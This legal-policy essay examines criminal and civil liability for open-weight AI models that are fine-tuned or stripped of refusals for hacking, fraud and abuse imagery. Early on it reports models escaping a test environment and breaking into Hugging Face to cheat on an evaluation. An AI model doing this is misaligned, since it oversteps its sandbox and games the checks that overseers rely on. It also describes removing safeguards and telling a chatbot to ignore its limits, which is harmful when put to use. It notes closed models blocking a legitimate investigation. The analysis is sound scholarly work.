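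Counting misused copies may also understate the damage. Someone with a network scanner still has to read its output and decide what to do next, but a model can do much of that work and attack many targets at once. Uren describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models, to cheat on a security evaluation. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Uren thought open-weight models would soon be able to do the same.

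This strengthens the original case for tool offences, because more of an attack depends on the tool's supplier when the attacker needs to know less. The German government defended its bill in 2006 partly on the ground that hacking tools were fairly easy to use.

The same incident shows why defenders value open weights. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which kept sensitive data in-house. With the model's help, it examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it said would usually take days. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. Its reason for needing one is still convincing,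 because security staff have to handle real attack code and refusals designed to stop criminals can also block legitimate investigations.

Nobody can recall a published exploit or set of weights. An exploit for one flaw becomes less useful as owners install the fix, but a model can look for flaws in software written after the model was released. However, better closed models may find those flaws first. According to Uren, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced ones. That gives defenders some time if they have access to the better models and install fixes promptly, but a small hospital with old equipment may be unable to do either.

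### Responsibility and the decision to release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They warn that a model's dangers may be discovered only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. They also argue that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove that release is safe. On this view, releasing capable weights is worse than releasing an ordinary hacking tool, because the developers know less about what they are releasing and may be giving it to many more people.

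Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, starts from the opposite position in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). Anyone can use Drupal to run a fraudulent website, but he blames the site's owner for that, not the project. He holds the project responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles security flaws in its own code. For AI, that would mean holding developers responsible for testing and release decisions, product builders for what they let a model do, and users for deliberate misuse.

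Though attractive, the principle does not absolve the base developer, because the company in the invented case controlled the decision to publish. For open weights, that decision may be the last chance to prevent some kinds of harm. Buytaert accepts this and calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

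The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who must produce the evidence. Özcan and colleagues expect the developer to show that a release is safe enough, while Buytaert expects the government to show that it is too dangerous. In the invented case, the report on the model's hacking ability might not satisfy either side. Özcan and colleagues could cite it as a reason to delay the release until the company had better safeguards. Buytaert would want to know whether a similar model was already available and whether the likely attacks would be catastrophic. He does not count ordinary fraud and abuse as catastrophic.

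The tool offences include no test of what people can already use, the question Buytaert raises and one close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk. They apply the same tests of purpose and likelihood to a scanner that duplicates existing tools and to a model with entirely new abilities. Some AI developers accept that capability should matter. Buytaert reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Mandatory tests would also remove most of the legal advantage developers get from not knowing what their models can do.

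### American free-speech limits on a ban

If Congress made it a crime to publish certain weights, developers would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment. Three appeals court cases from around 2000 about software suggest how judges might approach the challenge, though none concerned anything like an AI model.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but American export rules required a government licence to post such programs online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges in California held that the rules unlawfully restricted speech before publication. The panel reasoned that programmers used source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion without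 prompt court review. The full appeals court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. The decision is therefore influential but not a binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer on whether the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. Another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, and it said a program's capabilities are relevant when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

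*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the case closest to a tool offence. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued under section 1201, the ban on tools for breaking digital locks. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting the program or linking to it. Because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it, the government only had to show that the rule served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

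One can argue that weights are not speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a message, they come from a training process rather than a human author, and people publish them mainly so that computers can run them. The reasoning in *Junger* depends on programmers reading source code, so it does not easily extend to weights.

The opposing argument is that researchers publish weights to share scientific results, and other researchers learn from studying them. The court in *Corley* did not limit its protection to code that people can easily read. A model also produces text, and a law that banned weights because of the information they might give people would look more like censorship than a law about breaking into computers.

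Under *Corley*, even if weights are speech, a court could uphold a restriction aimed at what a model does, as long as the restriction was reasonably narrow. A ban limited to models shown to be capable of breaking into well-defended networks would have a fair chance of being upheld. A ban on all open weights would be harder to uphold because it would restrict a great deal of harmless research. A rule requiring developers to get a licence before publishing would be the most exposed to the objections in *Bernstein*, especially if officials could refuse without giving clear reasons or delay indefinitely.

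## Who is liable when a model is fine-tuned for abuse?

The criminals in the hypothetical case could not use the company's model for break-ins until somebody had removed its refusals. They may have done this themselves, downloaded a copy that a stranger had altered, or paid someone for access to one. The people involved can therefore include a modifier who changes the model, a site that hosts it, a seller who charges for it, and a user who commits the crime. The user is guilty of the break-in under ordinary hacking law. The modifier and the seller are usually closer to that crime than the base model's developer, and Britain has recently created offences aimed at people in their position.

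### Modifiers under the older tool offences

The older tool offences cover modified software as well as software written for crime. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers software "designed or adapted" primarily for computer crime. Section 3A(1) of the UK's Computer Misuse Act applies to anyone who "adapts" an article intending it to be used in an offence. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, included programs modified with criminal intent, if outward signs show that intent. Fine-tuning can therefore turn a lawful model into a hacking tool, and the modifier's aims then matter instead of the base developer's.

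British law also covers dealers who don't modify a model themselves. Under *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, it is an offence to obtain an article "with a view to its being supplied" for use in a computer crime. Someone who buys a modified model to resell to criminals is guilty even if they haven't sold it yet.

Modifiers often publish only an adapter, a small file containing their changes to the original weights. An adapter trained purely for break-ins has a much clearer purpose than the general model it alters. The German court cited a similar idea from commentary on the counterfeiting law, which some scholars apply only to programs with a separable module whose sole use is forgery. By analogy, a court could treat the adapter as a hacking tool and the base model as an ordinary program. The defence would reply that an adapter is even less of a "computer program"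 than a full set of weights, since it can't do anything without the base model.

### A testing company, a chatbot seller and a hobbyist

Suppose three modifiers download the same open-weight model. A security company fine-tunes it to run penetration tests. A seller fine-tunes it to write attack programs and fraudulent emails, then advertises it on a criminal forum as a chatbot that never refuses. A hobbyist removes only the refusals and posts the result with a note saying it will answer any question.

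The security company's model may be the most dangerous of the three, because specialists trained it to break into networks. But the company is safe under all these laws as long as its staff use the model only on systems whose owners have agreed to it. If it sells the model to other testers, it would be wise to check who they are, as Fortra does with Cobalt Strike. If it posts the weights publicly, it is in much the same position as the researcher who published the router exploit. German law would probably protect it, but British law might not.

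The seller is the easiest to convict. The fine-tuning adapted the model for crime, the advertisement shows the seller's intent, and the customers came from a criminal forum. American prosecutors would have to rely on accessory liability or conspiracy, but the seller resembles Backpage much more than FedEx on the factors Just Security draws from those two cases. The help is tailored to crime, the customers are mostly criminals, and the business exists to serve them.

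The fraudulent emails are a separate issue because Article 6 and section 3A do not cover fraud. In Britain, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply articles for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two under section 3A, so the British seller of a chatbot that only writes deceptive messages can face a longer sentence than the seller of one that only writes exploits.

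### Why the hobbyist is the hard case

The hobbyist's change matters to criminals because the original model would have refused to help them. But it is hard to say that the hobbyist adapted the model for crime. Removing refusals makes a model more suitable for break-ins, but under the German ruling, being suitable for a crime does not make that crime a program's purpose. The court thought its test would probably agree with commentators who ask whether the ability to commit the crime is a core component of the program, and in the hobbyist's version that ability is one of thousands.

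The British belief-based offence fits the hobbyist slightly better. People who look for a model without refusals are self-selected, so the share of criminals among them is probably higher. In the earlier example, a million people downloaded the company's model and 100 of them misused it. Suppose that 20,000 people download the hobbyist's version, including 80 of those 100. The chance that a given copy is misused is 80 ÷ 20,000, or 0.4 percent. This is 40 times the rate for the original but still far below the "strong possibility" that the government described to the House of Lords. The hobbyist would probably also pass the test in the Winny case, because misuse remains exceptional.

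One argument for punishing the hobbyist is that the change affects only requests the original model refused, most of which the base developer thought harmful. The hobbyist also spares less skilled criminals from having to modify the model themselves. Someone who posts a modified general-purpose model can point to its legitimate uses, such as writing letters and translating, but users could already do those things with the original.

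However, models often refuse legitimate requests. Hugging Face's staff could not get the leading closed models to analyse a real break-in, and a novelist or a poisons specialist may have similar trouble. The hobbyist's altered model helps these people too. The danger it adds depends on how many altered copies are already online, which is not a factor in the older hacking-tool offences.

The hobbyist probably escapes liability under most of these laws, unless other evidence shows a criminal aim. A description that boasts about malware would be such evidence, and so would helping a user who mentions a planned break-in. A legislature that wants to punish the hobbyist without this evidence needs a different mental element, such as recklessness or a duty to take reasonable precautions. Those tests would also apply to many people who mean no harm, including someone who accidentally weakens a model's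 safeguards while modifying it.

### Criminal chatbots since WormGPT

WormGPT, the best-known crime chatbot, appeared on a hacking forum in 2023 and closed that August. Its developer sold subscriptions and reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The security company SlashNext tested it and got it to write a persuasive email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice. KrebsOnSecurity traced the service to a young Portuguese programmer. The project described itself as uncensored rather than criminal, as a hobbyist might describe a similarly altered model, but its advertising on the forum made that hard to believe.

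Other sellers have since reused the name. Cato Networks, another security company, examined two later versions in 2025 and found that one relied on Mistral's Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok, which the company offers through its own servers. The seller of the Grok version had apparently just added instructions for the model to ignore its usual limits.

It is often unclear what the sellers of these chatbots have built. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites a report that Xanthorox, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025, was purpose-built for attacks and ran on private machines. In February 2026, Google's threat analysts found that it instead depended on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, because customers will pay more for a secret criminal model than for a disguised version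 of a public one.

Crime chatbots are therefore weak evidence about the harm that fine-tuning does. Criminals may not need a specialised model. DeepSeek-R1, a general open-weight model, scored more than 90 percent on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for attacks, according to De Gregorio. Answering such questions is much easier than breaking into a network, but the result suggests that a general model without refusals could be more useful to criminals than WormGPT was. If so, hobbyists who remove refusals from general models may matter more than people who sell crime chatbots.

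It is also unclear whether section 3A covers a chatbot sold by subscription, because the section punishes supplying an "article" and the customer receives only access to a program. Adam Mudd pleaded guilty to that offence over a service that attacked websites for paying customers, so prosecutors evidently think a service can count. Mudd did not contest the point, so no court had to decide it.

### Prosecutions in Shanghai and Wisconsin and a lawsuit in Virginia

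Prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone with fine-tuning a language model for hackers or with selling such a model, and the closest cases concern other conduct.

In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an app that offered AI companions, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They had written instructions that bypassed the underlying model's restrictions, and paying users had sexual conversations with it. The developers appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. The case shows that a court may hold people who adapt a model responsible for its output. But these developers ran the service and earned money from it, and their crime was producing obscene content, not supplying a tool. Someone who only publishes modified weights is much less involved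 in any particular conversation.

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. According to the company, members used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on Microsoft's servers, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its claims relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the American ban on breaking digital locks.

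The suit is a poor precedent for open weights because its claims depend on the models having been on Microsoft's computers. Someone who alters a downloaded model has not broken into anything or stolen anyone's account. Prosecutors and companies have a simpler case when the model is closed, since the person altering it usually has to commit an ordinary computer crime to gain access.

People who use modified models are much more likely to be prosecuted than those who supply the models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene images of children. They did not charge the company that had released the model.

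### Britain's offence on models that generate child abuse images

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the closest thing to a tool offence written for AI. It will make it a crime to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so a court will not have to decide whether model weights are a program or whether a subscription is an article.

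The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains why the government wanted the offence. It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or share child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI, but not to own or sell a model fine-tuned to produce them. Offenders were altering ordinary image models, sometimes to imitate a particular child, and selling the results for large profits. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, found one webpage with links to models imitating 128 named victims.

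The IWF also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the factsheet reports as an increase of 26,385 percent. That figure implies only 13 videos the year before, which is mostly why it is so high. The IWF then found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on where its analysts look, but they are still much better evidence of harm from modified models than the advertisements for crime chatbots are.

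The offence depends heavily on the words "for use", which the Act does not explain. English law has a similar phrase in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which covers articles "made or adapted for use for causing injury". An ordinary kitchen knife is not such an article just because it can injure someone, but a bottle deliberately smashed to make a weapon is. On that reading, a general image model is like the kitchen knife, and a copy fine-tuned on abuse images is like the bottle. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. But the section has no exception for developers, so their protection depends on how courts interpret "for use".

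Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Under section 3A, by contrast, prosecutors must prove what a supplier intended or believed. The new offence is therefore harsher on a dealer who sells a collection of image models without looking at them. The maker of a generator has no such defence, presumably because it is hard to adapt a model for that use without knowing it.

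Possession alone is also a crime, unlike under section 3A. A law against owning nmap would criminalise most network administrators, but hardly anyone has a good reason to own a model fine-tuned to produce child abuse images. The main exception is people who test or investigate such models. The Act protects the intelligence agencies and those working on online safety for Ofcom, the communications regulator. It also protects anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An independent researcher could use that defence, but would have to persuade a court after being charged.

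AI companies could not fully test whether their own models would produce abuse images, because making or possessing the images was a crime whatever the reason, as the government explained in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Act creates a separate testing defence, which lets ministers permit chosen organisations to possess generators for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. The defence gives those organisations more certainty than a vague phrase like France's "legitimate reason", but it does not protect researchers whom ministers have not approved.

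The offence also closes a gap in the Computer Misuse Act, whose rule on acts abroad covers British individuals but not British companies. Under the new section, a company formed in the United Kingdom can be guilty for what it does abroad, and a director who consents to the offence is also guilty. The law still does not reach an anonymous modifier with no British connection.

In August 2026, the official text still marked section 72 as not in force and gave no start date. The same was true of the almost identical offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland in Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

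### What a hosting site has to know

A modifier who posts weights under a false name can be hard to find. De Gregorio adds that tracing an attack back to a particular open-weight model is difficult, because attackers can disable identifying marks in its output and run it without leaving records. The site that hosts the model is often the only party in the chain with a known address.

The British offence treats sites that store users' files more leniently than other suppliers. Such a site is not guilty if it did not know that a user's files contained an abuse-image generator and promptly removed them once it found out. Other suppliers must also show that they had no cause to suspect it. The difference is sensible, because a site with a huge number of uploads will always have some cause to suspect that a few are illegal. But it also gives sites little legal reason to look for illegal files.

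That allowance does not extend to a site set up for abuse. Section 77 of the Act makes it a separate offence to run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, twice that for the generator offence. Section 77 had also not come into force by August.

Section 3A has no special rule for sites that host hacking models. A site that doesn't know about an upload cannot believe that anyone is likely to misuse it, but that changes if someone reports a crime chatbot's weights and the site leaves them online. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts on roughly the same terms as the new British offence. Hosts lose that protection if they learn of illegal content and do not act quickly.

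Prosecutors must prove more under American law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorist groups on social media, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. Just Security takes this as further support for the view that a general service does not become an accomplice just because criminals use it, even if it knows they do. On that basis, a site that only stores an altered model for free would be hard to convict, while one that promotes models made for crime or helps their sellers find customers would be at much greater risk of conviction.

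### Bans on nudification tools

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The British government added an offence of making, adapting or supplying them while the bill was in the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The offence is now in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and carries up to three years in prison. Unlike the offence on child abuse images, it has been in force since 29 June 2026, when the first group of measures described in the law firm DWF's guide for police, *Crime and Policing Act*, took effect. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is non-binding guidance for officers on the offence.

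Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the modifier adapted or supplied the tool for making fake intimate images. They do not have to prove what the modifier wanted or believed. The accused can still avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone without that person's consent.

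This test could catch the hobbyist whom the hacking laws miss. Suppose the hobbyist removes the filters from an image model and posts it with sample pictures of undressed celebrities. They may sincerely see it as a technical demonstration, but a reasonable person would probably see a nudification tool. The hobbyist could also hardly prove that they took all reasonable steps, because they had just removed the filters. The developer of a general image model is much safer, because a reasonable person would not normally conclude that the company supplies it for nudification.

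Sending people to prison for failing to see what a reasonable person would have seen is open to serious objection, but the objection is weaker for fake nudes than for hacking tools. Few people have an honest need to create fake nudes of others, so the law puts little useful work at risk. If the same test applied to hacking tools, no one who made a password cracker could be sure how a jury would judge it.

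| British offence | Object | State of mind | Possession | Maximum sentence | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3A, hacking tools | Any article | Criminal intent, or belief that misuse is likely | Only obtaining a tool for crime | 2 years | Yes |
| Abuse-image generators | A thing made or adapted for creating the images | Suppliers must prove they had no cause to suspect | Covered | 5 years | Not by August 2026 |
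| Nudification tools | A thing for creating fake intimate images | What a reasonable person would conclude | Not covered | 3 years | Since 29 June 2026 |

In England and Wales, only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious offences, can try someone for creating an intimate image without consent, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). The supplier of a nudification tool can therefore receive a longer sentence than a person who uses it once. For hacking tools, users face higher penalties than suppliers. The difference makes some sense, because one nudification tool can produce images of thousands of people. South Korea punishes users much more severely, with up to seven years in prison for creating such an image and up to three for possessing or even watching one.

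The EU has chosen regulation instead of a new crime. In May 2026, negotiators for its Parliament and member states agreed to amend the AI Act to prohibit AI systems for creating non-consensual intimate images or child abuse images. The agreement also covered systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for practices prohibited by the Act can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines this large should worry a company that sells an app, but not someone who modifies a model anonymously and has no business to lose.

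### The EU's one-third threshold for modifiers

The AI Act also places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the base developer. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider too if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Such a modifier has to document the changes, including any new training data, but does not take over the duties for the rest of the model. If the original was among the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the modifier also has to assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

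Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model shows how high the threshold is. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

- The original training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations.
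- One third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25.
- Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7, or about 2.4 × 10^19.

The fine-tuning would have to be about 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the modifier would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Meta did. Hardly anyone outside a large AI company could afford that.

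If a modifier does not know how much computing power the base developer used, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. It is a third of 10^25 calculations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22, is more than 1,000 times the computing power used for fine-tuning in the example.

The threshold is a sensible way to decide who must document a model, since a company that retrains one on trillions of tokens has in effect built a new model. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach it at present. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so the hobbyist and the chatbot seller both stay far below the threshold.

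## Can the original developer be sued or regulated for later misuse?

A developer may have to pay for damage from a crime it never intended, because civil liability often depends on carelessness rather than intent. In the United States, the victim of a crime involving an altered model could sue the base developer for negligence. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the victim would struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the release. Legislators have also begun to regulate powerful models directly. Most of their laws require developers to assess and disclose risks before release, and hardly any hold them responsible for what a stranger later does to the model.

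### The duty to protect strangers from criminals

Suppose criminals download the hobbyist's version of the company's model, which has no refusals, and use it to shut down a hospital's network. An ambulance has to take a patient to a more distant hospital, and the patient dies on the way. The criminals are anonymous and the hobbyist has no money, so the family sues the company. The family must prove that the company owed the patient a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the death. They need only show that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

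*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability. It explains that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Judges can make exceptions for reasons of policy, and have often done so for ordinary sellers. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have a driving licence. But in 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory that keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The case arose from the death of Robert Stevens in the 2001 anthrax attacks.

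The company would compare itself to the car dealer, while the family would compare it to the laboratory. The model has far more legitimate users than anthrax does, which favours the company. But the company's own tests showed that the model could write working exploits, and a car dealer seldom has comparable test results about its cars. According to Ramakrishnan, some people in the industry think base developers should owe nothing for misuse. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for instance, would confine liability to specific applications of a technology. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible but leaves open how far the duty should extend.

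The kind of harm also matters. Negligence law mainly protects people against injury and property damage, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan notes that this rule could be an obstacle if a hacker stole a customer's money from a bank. Most victims of computer break-ins lose money or privacy, so the patient's family has a better claim than most victims would.

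### What a careful developer would do before release

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. If a precaution only reduces the danger, its burden should be compared with the harm it would prevent.

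The company expected criminals to misuse about 100 of the million copies. Suppose that each misuse does $200,000 of damage on average, and that the company could wait three months while software makers fix the flaws the model can find:

- The expected harm is 100 × $200,000, or $20 million.
- If waiting would prevent 40 percent of the harm, it saves $8 million.
- If waiting costs the company $3 million in lost business, a careful company would wait.
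- But if each of the other 999,900 downloaders also loses $6 worth of use, the burden rises to about $9 million, and releasing at once is reasonable.

A jury would have no reliable figures for most of this and would have to make rough estimates. The last step still shows why it matters whether a court counts benefits to people other than the developer. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm however careful it was. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, largely because a negligence standard can count such benefits. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals from a crypto wallet. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, a result that virtually any court would reject.

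According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good argument for companies that charge for their models, since they can cover the harm from their income. It is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer that gives a model away collects little of its value but would still have to pay for all the damage.

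A developer that follows industry practice may still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio reports would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that voluntary AI safety standards can influence court decisions, because courts look for reasonable rather than merely common practice.

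One obvious precaution is to test what the model can do after fine-tuning it for misuse. OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight model in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. This makes it harder for another large company to argue that such tests are impractical. The tests can still miss abilities because, as Ramakrishnan points out, people may discover the best ways to draw them out only after the model's release.

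A staged release is another precaution, and it would also help the company under British law. Organisations that run critical infrastructure can get the model first and use it to find and fix flaws in their systems. According to Ramakrishnan, Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful closed models in this way, so the family's lawyers would certainly ask why the company did not.

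A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns certain things. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers including staff of EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by removing material relevant to biological weapons before training. The resulting models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, though they could still use such information if a prompt supplied it. Filtering is much less promising for preventing hacking, because exploiting a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as fixing it. A filter strict enough to hinder criminals might also make the model bad at programming.

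Ramakrishnan reports that researchers have not yet succeeded in building refusals that nobody can remove, so the family could not fairly blame the company for failing to install them. The family's best argument may be that the company knew its safeguards would not hold, and so should have kept the weights private or delayed releasing them.

### Foreseeable crimes and missing evidence

Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, not on what this one believed. A company that never tested its model could not benefit from its ignorance as Kaneko did in the Winny case, because failing to test may itself be negligent. The company also need not have foreseen this particular hobbyist or hospital. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and developers have known for years that people remove refusals from open-weight models.

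The company would next argue that the criminals caused the death. American courts have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan cites, makes an exception when the likelihood of the crime is what made the act careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk cannot blame everything on the thief who takes one, because the reason to guard the keys was to prevent theft. Likewise, if the company should have delayed the release to prevent break-ins, the exception would apply to a break-in.

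The same reasoning covers the hobbyist, whose change was at least as foreseeable as the crime, but it would not cover every modifier. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. Courts would be very unlikely to hold the developer strictly liable unless it had reason to distrust the university. The company in the hospital case, by contrast, gave the weights to everyone, knowing that some people would remove the safeguards.

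The family is most likely to fail on causation. It has to show that the criminals used the company's model, and attacks with open-weight models are hard to trace. Suppose investigators can narrow the source of the attack code to four open-weight models, each equally likely. The chance that the company's model wrote the code is then 25 percent, and the family needs more than 50 percent.

Even if the family proves that the criminals used the company's model, the family must also show that the attack would have failed without that model. If another open-weight model could have written the same exploit, the company's release probably made no difference to the patient. The risk of liability is therefore greatest for the first developer to release a particular ability, in the months before others catch up. The family must also link the death to the specific precaution the company failed to take.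 Showing that the company should have waited three months does little to help the family if the attack came a year after the release.

Courts sometimes relax these requirements when the defendant was plainly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but an appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages. Ramakrishnan thinks a judge might show similar leniency to someone injured in an AI-assisted attack. A victim's family would need evidence of carelessness about as clear as the captain's, such as proof that executives ignored an internal warning about the risk to hospitals.

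### Supplying a general product and encouraging its misuse

The family could instead argue that the company helped the criminals and is therefore responsible for their wrong as well as its own. This is the civil counterpart of accessory liability, and for more than forty years the US Supreme Court has usually protected suppliers of general-purpose products from it.

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorder copied films from television. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony, 5–4. It found that most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which was lawful, and held that a company could sell equipment capable of substantial lawful use even if some buyers infringed copyright.

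The file-sharing companies in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005) also had a product with lawful uses, but they lost. They had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier service shut down by copyright suits, and their advertising income grew with the amount of copying. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. It counted the companies' failure to develop filters as further evidence of that aim, but said this failure would not be enough by itself. On that reasoning, publishing a model with weak safeguards would not by itself prove that the developer aimed to promote crime.

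The Court narrowed this kind of liability again in March 2026. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were repeat infringers, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion, which an appeals court later set aside. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that the result was unanimous, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that courts should keep other forms of secondary liability.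 The law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* that the ruling may also affect generative AI services.

Courts have ruled much the same way in cases about violence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies because the Islamic State used their platforms. The companies knew in general that the group used them, but they had treated its posts like everyone else's and had no particular connection to the attack.

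*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is the closest case to a dispute about removable safeguards. Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, and that they had not made their serial numbers impossible for criminals to remove. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the gun makers. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and failing to improve a design in a way that federal law did not require could not make them accomplices. A developer could make a similar argument about refusals that a modifier can remove.

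In these cases, a supplier that offers the same thing to everyone is fairly safe from liability, even if it knows some customers are criminals. It becomes liable when it encourages the crime or tailors the product to it. By that standard, the company with the general model is fairly safe, but the seller who advertises a crime chatbot on a hacking forum is not.

But these five cases decided only when one party is liable for another's wrong, not whether a supplier can be liable for its own carelessness. In the gun case, Mexico had to allege that the gun makers aided a crime because a 2005 federal law blocks most suits against them over the criminal misuse of their products. AI developers have no such law. A judge who wants to protect them could borrow the Court's reasoning when deciding whether a duty of care exists, but the five cases don't require it.

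### Product liability and free software

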